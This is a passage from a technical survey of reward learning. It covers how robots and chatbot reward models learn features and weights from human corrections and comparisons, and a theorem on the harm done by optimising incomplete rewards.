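Ngui and colleagues are right that only the moved object can explain the edit, but the edit doesn't show why the person moved it. Moving the laptop away from the arm can also move it away from a mug or closer to the edge of the table, and the person may have cared about one of those distances. The edit also doesn't show whether the laptop matters because it is a laptop or because it is fragile. Edits with other objects would help to distinguish between these explanations. The robot can't use edits to learn preferences about its own movement, such as its speed,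 so the researchers see edits as an addition to pushes and traces.

The method, called FERRET, uses traces in the same way as FERL, except that an object can move instead of the arm. The researchers tested a relational model, which receives a hand-built description of each object, including its type, its position relative to the robot's hand and whether it is open, fragile or hot. They also tested two versions of a graph model, which works out relations between objects from their positions. They made all the traces themselves and compared the models with FERL in three situations:

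- **A laptop to avoid.** When the arm moved, every model learned the feature. When the laptop moved, only the relational model learned it consistently. The graph models avoided too wide an area, and FERL's inputs didn't contain enough information about the scene.
- **A laptop beside a harmless cup.** When the arm moved, no model worked out that only the laptop mattered. When the laptop moved, the relational model came close to the true feature. The graph models again avoided too much, and FERL failed.
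- **A laptop to avoid only when carrying an open cup.** Here the researchers moved the arm, and added traces with a closed cup to show that the person had no preference. The graph models had almost no error for the closed cup, while FERL avoided the laptop with either cup.

The case of the laptop beside the cup is the best evidence for the method, because the same model failed with one kind of trace and succeeded with the other. But it covers only one arrangement of objects, and the people who provided the traces knew what the model needed. Ngui and colleagues plan a user study to find out when people would choose to move the robot rather than the objects.

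FERRET adds a feature to the robot's list but doesn't yet learn its weight. The researchers suggest that people could stop moving the laptop as soon as the path becomes acceptable, which would show how much they value clearance. The person also has to notice that a feature is missing, because the robot can't detect this itself. Somebody still has to decide in advance which properties of objects the robot records. If "fragile" isn't one of them, moving a fragile vase many times won't teach the robot to be careful with a fragile bowl.

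## Features found in comparisons of language-model answers

Robot designers can guess which properties of a vase matter, but a complete list is much harder to draw up for a chatbot's answers, which can differ in length, tone, accuracy, politics and many other ways. Companies that train language models therefore usually don't write one. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a neural network called a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. The Boltzmann choice model, with a β of 1, converts these scores, r, into predictions of people's choices. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

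A single score hides disagreement. If 51 per cent of people prefer A, a chatbot that always gives A will disappoint the other 49 per cent every time. The score also doesn't show why A won. Three recent methods try to recover weighted features from the choices themselves. They rest on explicit signals, because people compared the answers when somebody asked them to, unlike the mouse and eye movements that Chang and colleagues used for the same task. (A partial exception is a collection of Reddit upvotes, which people cast for other readers.)

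### Shared features and personal weights

At Google DeepMind, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give everybody the same features but different weights:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and h is the person. A neural network computes the features φ from the text. To train it, the researchers need many raters' choices, with anonymous labels showing which choices came from the same person. They fit the network and all the raters' weights together. For a new person, they freeze the features and fit only that person's weights, which takes few examples.

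Suppose two features have values of 3 and 1 for answer A, and 1 and 2 for answer B. A person with weights of 0.5 and 0 scores A higher than B by 1 and picks A with probability 0.73. A person with weights of −0.5 and 1 scores A lower than B by 2 and picks A with probability 0.12.

Barreto and colleagues suggest that each learned feature can be read as a criterion people use, but the choices don't determine what the criteria are. In the example, we could replace the two features with their sum and difference. The first person's weights would become 0.25 and 0.25, the second person's 0.25 and −0.75, and every probability would stay the same. If the original features were length and politeness, the new ones would be mixtures of the two. The learned features have no names, and neither does the extra driving feature that Katz and colleagues learned from comparisons of routes.

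### More raters or more comparisons

A model can fit its training data well and still predict other people's choices badly. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between its average error in training and in the whole population:

gap ≤ [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))] / 3m

In this formula, m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. V_within measures how much the model's error varies across one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much its average error varies between people. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and g is ln(2/δ).

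Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, with errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

Extra comparisons from the same 100 people barely help, because they give no information about anyone else. With 1,000 comparisons in total, the limit is lowest when each comes from a different person.

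One comparison per rater is not enough in practice. The formula applies only to a model chosen before anyone has seen the data. The researchers also derive a looser limit for trained models, but to apply it to new people, they need a further set of comparisons from each person to fit that person's weights.

### Invented raters

Barreto and colleagues simulated raters so that they could control how much the raters disagreed. They programmed 13 features of an answer, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater either liked or disliked each feature, which allows for 8,192 different raters, and always picked the answer with the higher total score across the features.

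The reward model was given the texts and the choices but not the 13 features. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, a version with 32 learned features predicted about 70 per cent of their other choices. The researchers also fitted personal weights to the features inside an ordinary reward model, trained without labels showing who made each choice. This did no better than scoring answers the same way for everyone, so the rater labels seem to be essential. Two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten examples in their prompts.

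This test suited the method because the raters' preferences were weighted sums of features and the raters never made mistakes. Their tastes were also arbitrary. A language model has probably learned a lot about what people like, but that knowledge doesn't help it predict the choices of a rater who dislikes adverbs and loves synonyms.

A second set of tests came closer to real preferences by using existing reward models, trained on human choices, as the raters. There were eight raters for one dataset and ten for another, and the tests used only pairs on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority. After 50 comparisons from a new rater, the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But each rater represents the average opinion of a group, and none of the experiments tested the method on individual people.

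### Directions of greatest difference

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, find features using an existing reward model, without rater labels or a newly trained network. The reward model converts each answer into 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, which its last layer combines into a score. For each of 550,000 comparisons, the researchers subtract the rejected answer's numbers from the chosen answer's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, followed by the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction acts as a feature, and the researchers call the result Decomposed Reward Models.

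Suppose there are only two numbers, which happen to measure length and formatting. Four comparisons give the differences (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The average squared difference is 2.5 for each number, and the average product of the two is 2. These averages form the covariance matrix:

Σ = [2.5, 2; 2, 2.5]

The direction of greatest variation is (1, 1), meaning longer and more formatted, with a variance of 2.5 + 2 = 4.5. The other direction is (1, −1), meaning longer but less formatted, with a variance of 0.5.

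People chose the longer answer in two of these comparisons and the shorter one in the other two. Reversing a choice flips the signs of its difference but doesn't change the squares or the product. The choices can therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which the researchers' derivation sets to zero. So the directions mostly describe how the answers differed rather than what people liked about them.

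The method first uses people's preferences when a new user makes a few choices. It gives each direction more weight the better that direction predicts those choices, and Luo and colleagues note that the reverse of each direction needs considering too. If the user makes one choice, with a difference of (2, 1) in length and formatting, "longer and more formatted" gives that choice a probability of 0.89 and its reverse gives it 0.11. "Longer but less formatted" gives it 0.67 and its reverse 0.33. Using these probabilities as weights, scaled to add up to 1, gives a reward of about 0.40 per unit of length and 0.16 per unit of formatting.

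Luo and colleagues tested 100 directions on two collections of comparisons. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, while RPR includes categories such as humour and scientific rigour. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly. It gives the better of two versions for random directions.

| Test and reward model | Single score | Random directions | Principal components |
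|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| RewardBench, Llama3-8B | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| RPR, Gemma-2B | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| RPR, Llama3-8B | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |

Principal components did best every time, but with the smaller model, random directions produced most of the gain. Much of that model's benefit therefore came from fitting weights to a few examples, whatever the directions were. The "users" were test categories, such as humour, where the method saw five comparisons and then predicted the rest. A real person might want humour in a birthday message and rigour in a medical answer.

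The researchers also tried an ordinary language model in place of the reward model. Their results show gains of about 9 and 7 per cent over a trained single score, and of 7.8 and 26 per cent over random directions, but they report the second pair of figures as the gains over the single score.

The evidence that individual directions have a clear meaning is weaker. One direction predicted 96 per cent of the humour choices, compared with 69 per cent for the single score. But it also tied for best on user-friendliness, and the researchers picked it as the best of 100 directions using the same comparisons they used to report its accuracy. They did not examine by hand what each direction measures.

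### Features with descriptions

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for features that people can read. Their method, WIMHF, distinguishes measurable preferences (the ways a dataset's answers differ) from expressed preferences (the differences that predict people's choices).

A text-embedding model converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a small number of features. It has 32 features, of which about four are nonzero for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of it and negative if answer B does.

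GPT-5 then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, only 4.9 passed. This is a reason to doubt that directions like Luo and colleagues' usually have simple names, though it isn't a direct test of them because the researchers used general text encodings instead of a reward model's.

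The last step tests each feature against the choices:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bz + cℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. The researchers include ℓ because people often prefer longer answers. The coefficient b measures how strongly the feature predicts a choice between answers of similar length.

Movva and colleagues measured prediction with AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The 32 features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. The features' improvement over guessing was 93 per cent of the reward model's on one dataset but only 30 per cent on another. At least one active feature matched 60 per cent of raters' written explanations of their choices, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

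The researchers also fitted personal weights for real people, using the Community Alignment dataset. Raters disagreed most about whether answers should use paragraphs or lists. Most preferred lists, but the researchers estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's weight on this one feature from 16 conversations improved AUC by up to 1.1 per cent. The gain is small, but developers can see what the system is adapting to, so a company could let a chatbot learn a user's formatting preferences without letting it learn their politics.

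With only a few conversations, the weights improved faster when the researchers picked comparisons whose answers differed most on that feature. In related work, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes that robots ask about features that earlier teaching left unclear. The proposal assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features.

### What voters thought of refusals

Two of the datasets contain opposite preferences about refusing harmful requests. The AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF to train a helpful and harmless assistant. In that dataset, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered that chance by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset.

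Movva and colleagues looked at the LMArena pairs in which this feature was strongest. In these pairs, one answer had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly preferred the less safe answer. Developers often mix several datasets, so they may be training a model on contradictory votes.

The researchers then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature, and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The "+37%" in the paper's abstract is a gain of 37 percentage points. Accuracy on other skills, such as maths and following instructions, did not change significantly.

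The relabelled model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers did not train a chatbot with it, so we don't know how much safer the chatbot would be. The gain came from overruling the voters' preferences, which WIMHF had identified. The researchers may well have been right to do this, but they can't use the votes to justify it.

### Adding signals by hand

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) chose four measurements of each answer in advance. They trained ten text models on HH-RLHF and added these measurements. The reward has one part for the text, one for the measurements and one for interactions between the two. The table shows the AUC of the best model.

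| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 |
| Text and refusal indicator | 0.76 |
| Text and length | 0.77 |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 |
| Text and all four | 0.84 |

These results suggest that a short list of hand-chosen features can improve the predictions of a neural network that already processes the whole answer. But the comparison may overstate how much the features help. Movva and colleagues got an AUC of 0.79 from text alone on a filtered version of HH-RLHF, so a better text model might have gained less from the features. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the filtering removed questions with objectively correct answers.

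The refusal indicator is also doubtful. It flagged 72 to 73 per cent of both the chosen and the rejected answers, far more than one would expect in a collection where many of the answers try to help, so it probably detects something broader, such as any apology or expression of doubt. Oprea and Bâra conclude that refusal by itself does little to distinguish the answers people prefer. A designer who chooses refusal as a feature still has to measure the right kind of refusal. WIMHF found a clear preference in the same collection by measuring something narrower, whether the answer went along with a violent or illegal request.

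### Features that comparisons miss or misname

Automatic discovery still depends on which answers people compare. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, researchers can't learn from the votes whether people would prefer traditional ones, just as the robot couldn't learn about tilt from two paths with the same tilt. Movva and colleagues found an example in two datasets whose raters received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, researchers asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content. Voters can only choose between the answers they are shown, whereas a robot's owner can teach it a missing feature by moving its arm.

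A feature can also be missing because the encoding doesn't capture it. Movva and colleagues excluded maths and coding questions partly because text encodings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. On such questions, WIMHF might report a preference for confident, well-formatted answers when people actually prefer correct ones.

Descriptions written afterwards can be wrong too. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description can pass the researchers' test with a correlation of about 0.18, which means it explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in its feature. Three outside researchers rated all 47 descriptions they saw as clear, but a clear description can still be inaccurate. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values.

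Even an accurate description may not identify what people value. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so a general dislike of environmentalism probably does not explain this. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model that learned a negative weight for sustainability could penalise a good answer to a question about reducing one's carbon footprint.

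Training a chatbot on such a reward can make a small mistake much worse. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a standard form of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/T), where r is the reward and T is a temperature, and then rescales the probabilities. If the reward model overrates a rare kind of answer by 2 points and T is 0.5, that answer becomes about 55 (e⁴) times as common as it should be, relative to the others. Because the answer was rare in the comparisons, the mistake would barely affect the reward model's measured accuracy.

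Developers could check a discovered feature by asking people about it directly, as *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes for features already on a list. A rater could say whether they object to sustainability or just to irrelevant advice. But people don't always have preferences about individual features. Somebody may prefer a football to a basketball, to use that paper's example, without caring about the bounciness, colour or size of balls in general.

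## What the cases share, and what a fixed list of features leaves out

All of these systems score behaviour using a list of features. They differ in who chose the features, how they treat a stated goal, and whether their tests could have revealed a missing feature.

| System | Signal | Who chose the features | Stated goal | Could the tests expose a missing feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, the pizza robot | Actions and button presses | Researchers (eight features) | Certain and complete | No, participants picked preferences from the list |
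| Inverse reward design | Weights written by a designer | Researchers | Evidence about one environment | Partly, some tests had no lava indicator |
| RLSP, the vase robot | State of a room | Researchers | Incomplete, so the robot adds inferred weights | No, the list covered everything the goal omitted |
| Bobu and colleagues on pushes | Pushes on a robot arm | Researchers | Start and end of the path | Yes, they removed features on purpose |
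| QuickLAP | Steering and speech | Researchers (six features) | Not separate from preferences | No, the true weights were all on listed features |
| EMPATHIC | Facial reactions | Researchers (three events) | Possible rewards known, but not which event earns which | No, only listed events earned rewards |
| Bobu and colleagues on feature traces | Traces, then pushes or demonstrations | The person, using inputs the researchers chose | Start and end of the path | Yes, but they told people which feature to teach |
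| WIMHF | Choices between chatbot answers | A neural network | Only the prompt | Partly, a model using the full text predicted choices better |

In half of these tests, the researchers' list of features already included everything the system had to learn, so a good result shows only that the system can recover weights. Treating the goal as incomplete, as in the lava and vase examples, doesn't remove the limits of a fixed list, because the system can fill in only what its features measure.

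Merker and colleagues and *Asking Smarter Questions* also allow for a list written by a language model.

### How one feature gets the credit for another

Suppose a person cares only about keeping a cup away from their own body, with a weight of 2, but the robot measures only the cup's distance from a laptop. The robot shows the person pairs of paths that always differ by one unit in each distance, and β is 1. The person picks the path farther from their body with probability:

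e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88

If that path is always farther from the laptop too, the robot sees the person pick the path farther from the laptop 88 per cent of the time. For a laptop weight of w, its model predicts this choice with probability eʷ / (eʷ + 1), so the weight that fits best is 2. The robot has mistaken the person's concern about their body for concern about the laptop, and more pairs of this kind will only make it more confident in that mistake.

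Now somebody moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, so that the path farther from the laptop is closer to the person. The robot predicts that the person will pick this path 88 per cent of the time, but they would pick it only 12 per cent.

The result changes if the two distances sometimes disagree in the training data.

| Pairs in which the distances agree | Person picks the path farther from the laptop | Learned laptop weight |
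|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 75% | 69% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the last row, the two distances are unrelated, so the choices look random to the robot, although the person is choosing as carefully as before. If the robot fixes the laptop weight at 1 and estimates β instead, the numbers in the last column become its estimates of β. A low β can therefore be a sign of a missing feature that is unrelated to the listed ones, which is how Bobu and colleagues use it for pushes. But the first row gives no such sign, because somebody who cared about the laptop would make exactly the same choices. The rows in between are also easy to misread, because a β of 0.8 suggests a person who cares about the laptop but is a little careless.

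The robot could check for carelessness by asking the same question twice. The person in this example would give the same answer both times with probability 0.79, compared with 0.5 for someone choosing at random. People may remember their first answer, so the robot should ask other questions in between. This check can show that the person cares about something unlisted, but not what it is. It also doesn't help when the two distances always agree.

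Features often occur together because one is a means to the other. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies what happens when people judge a situation by what it will lead to, and standard reward learning mixes this future value into the reward itself. A kitchen robot, for example, might notice that people like having flour on the table and keep fetching it after they have finished cooking. In one constructed example, the paper proves that the best behaviour under the learned reward is very bad under the true one, and it warns that "even slight conflation can cause severe misalignment".

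### Four faults in a feature list

A fixed list of features can fail in four ways, and each needs a different remedy. The list can omit a feature or measure one with the wrong shape or scale. A feature's weight can stay fixed when its importance changes, or features can interact in a way that a weighted sum of them can't express.

In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a person can add a missing feature by typing a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o checks whether the list already covers the remark. If not, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It can then broaden the laptop feature to all electronics and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. On seven simulated navigation problems, each with a different fault in the list, the system scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path and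 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59.

Twelve people then corrected a simulated robot arm. They rated the system significantly higher than the add-only method for understanding their intent (p = 0.006). But the researchers had set the preferences in advance and chosen widely shared ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. With this remedy, the robot depends on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The system also uses remarks only to choose features, so saying "Stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't raise the laptop weight.

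A feature can also be on the list but have the wrong mathematical form. Suppose the person stops caring about the laptop once the cup is 30 centimetres away, but the robot's distance feature increases with every extra metre. The robot learns a weight of 5 per metre of distance from choices between nearby paths, and has a weight of −1 per metre of travel. It will then carry the cup two metres further to get one metre further from the laptop, even if the cup was already far enough away.

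Bobu and colleagues used a laptop feature that measures only how far the cup enters a sphere around the laptop. This works if the engineers know the right radius, but people may want different ones. The engineers could instead split the distance into bands of 10 centimetres and give each band its own weight, so that the weights determine the shape. The cost is that one weight becomes ten for every metre, and the robot learns nothing about a band until a choice involves it. (The wrong scale is a separate problem, as when a change of units made the robot arm update tilt instead of distance from the laptop.)

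The importance of a feature can also depend on context. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a stove that a robot needs to avoid only when it is hot. Suppose the true weight on distance from the stove is 2 when it is hot and 0 when it is cold, and each case makes up half the data. If a person chooses between two paths whose distances from the stove differ by one unit, they pick the farther path 69 per cent of the time across both cases. A robot that fits a single weight to these choices learns 0.8, which is too low when the stove is hot and too high when it is cold.

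Their remedy is a calibrated feature, computed by a small neural network that takes the original feature and the full state and returns an adjusted value. It could, for example, give every distance from a cold stove the same value. To train the network, people compare two situations and say in which one the robot respects the feature better, or that the two are equal. The weights on the adjusted features can then stay the same in every context. In simulations where context affected one feature, this gave rewards up to 15 per cent more accurate than the best alternative after five to ten comparisons. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features.

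The main drawback is the extra questions. The simulations used 100 for each calibrated feature before the robot began to learn the weights, and in a study with 12 people, ratings of the calibrated features levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. In simulation, the network also failed to learn the paper's opening example, that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. This problem didn't appear in the user study, which had only a few distinct contexts. When the robot carried a sharp utensil near a person, six of the 12 participants wanted roughly the same behaviour, while the other six described five variations. A manufacturer could therefore use a common setting as a starting point, but many people would need to change it.

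Some features matter only in combination. Holding a cup of milk over a laptop is fine if the cup is upright, and tilting it is fine over a bowl. Only tilting it over the laptop is bad, with a reward of −10. A weighted sum can't represent this, because the effect of doing both has to equal the sum of the two separate effects, which are both zero. A least-squares fit to all four combinations of the two features gives each a weight of about −3.3. This penalises the dangerous combination too lightly, at about −6.7 instead of −10, and also penalises pouring milk into the bowl.

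The remedy is to add a feature that is 1 only when the cup is both tilted and over the laptop. But the number of possible pairs of features grows quickly, from 28 for eight features to 435 for thirty. Bobu and colleagues describe an earlier method that builds such combinations automatically, but it isn't suitable for continuous states and needs hand-made features to combine. Replacing the sum with a neural network would also allow interactions, but Bobu and colleagues point out that the choice of features limits what a robot can learn, however flexible the function that combines them.

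### What optimisation does to an omitted feature

These faults become more serious when a machine optimises its reward strongly and for a long time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that, under certain conditions, optimising a reward that omits part of what people value eventually makes them worse off without limit.

In their model, L attributes describe everything the human values about the world, but the robot's reward uses only J of them, with J < L. The model assumes that:

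- The human's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. C represents a limit on resources.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound, bᵢ.
- The robot's reward stays the same forever, and is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes.
- The robot moves continuously through feasible states and pushes its reward towards the highest feasible value, or without limit if there is no highest value.

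The theorem states that the following two claims are equivalent:

1. For every utility level u, the set of all states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact (closed and bounded).
2. For every u, every reward of the kind described, and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if bₖ < B, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower.

(If the robot's reward keeps returning towards its highest value without settling there, the theorem guarantees only that utility keeps returning to about u or lower.)

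The first claim means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. The threshold in the second claim requires that the omitted attribute can fall low enough to do that much damage.

For example, suppose a robot can trade care for speed one for one, and its reward includes only speed. Speed and care both start at zero, and their sum can't exceed zero. The table compares two possible utility functions. In one, an attribute with value s contributes −e⁻ˢ, so each further gain matters less and each further loss matters more. The other adds speed and care.

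| Speed | Care | Utility with −e⁻ˢ for each | Speed plus care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 | 0 |

The first utility function meets the theorem's condition, and the losses grow without limit. The second doesn't meet it, because the feasible states with a utility of at least 0 form an unbounded line. Under the second function, the robot can keep trading care for speed without doing any harm.

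The condition always fails when utility and the resource limit are both linear and there are at least two attributes. The effect of an incomplete reward then depends on what it omits. If care is worth twice as much as speed, a robot rewarded only for speed does unlimited harm, but one rewarded only for care does unlimited good. So the theorem doesn't show that every incomplete linear reward is disastrous.

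The harm is also limited if the omitted attribute can't fall very far. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommendation system, utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. If none of them can fall below zero, an equal split gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, in such cases, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound if the world settles into a final state.

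They propose three remedies, for which they also assume that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth. The first is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its current level. With a suitable reward, any gain for the robot is then an equal gain for the human. But this is hard in practice, because the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

The second is to let the human change the reward at regular intervals or switch the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the human reacts. It does help if the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up. The human can then include the J attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, so that small increases in the reward also increase utility, and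 repeat this until the J + 1 most valuable attributes are equally valuable.

The third combines the first two. At each step, the reward includes the attributes that are currently the most and least valuable per unit of resource. This eventually reaches the best feasible state, but the robot must keep all other attributes fixed and the human must keep updating the reward.

### The case for short lists

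The interactive remedy uses an incomplete list at every step, so the theorem supports revising short lists more than avoiding them. Short lists also need less data. If each weight can take one of five values, there are 125 possible combinations for three features and about 10²¹ for thirty. Each comparison between two paths gives at most one bit of information, so the robot needs at least 7 comparisons to identify the weights of three features and at least 70 for thirty, even if people never make mistakes.

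A longer list doesn't necessarily work better either. In its navigation tests, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* included a method that started with an exhaustive list of features and had GPT-4o remove the irrelevant ones. The method scored 1.00 when the original list's only fault was an irrelevant feature, but 0.43 when that list also lacked a relevant one, even though the exhaustive list should have included the missing feature.

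Readable weights can reveal an error that β can't. In the cup example, someone who sees a weight of 2 on distance from the laptop can tell the robot that they never cared about the laptop, and set that weight to zero without changing the others. This works only if people look at the weights and the features are named accurately.

Such a correction is harder when a method has no list of features, as with Mehta and Losey's. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate the reward for each action in each state and how uncertain that estimate is. The network learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. On standard benchmarks with simulated feedback, combining these signals worked better than using any one of them. The uncertainty shows where the robot may need more feedback, but the network has no laptop weight that the owner could set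 to zero.

A short list still needs regular revision, both to add features and to remove them. In a series of simulated tasks where the objects on the table changed after each correction, the typed-remark system learned the true reward after one or two corrections and continued to do well. The alternatives got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they collected irrelevant features. In the user study, however, people saw the robot's path beside the ideal one before typing each correction, whereas at home they would have to notice for themselves that something was wrong.
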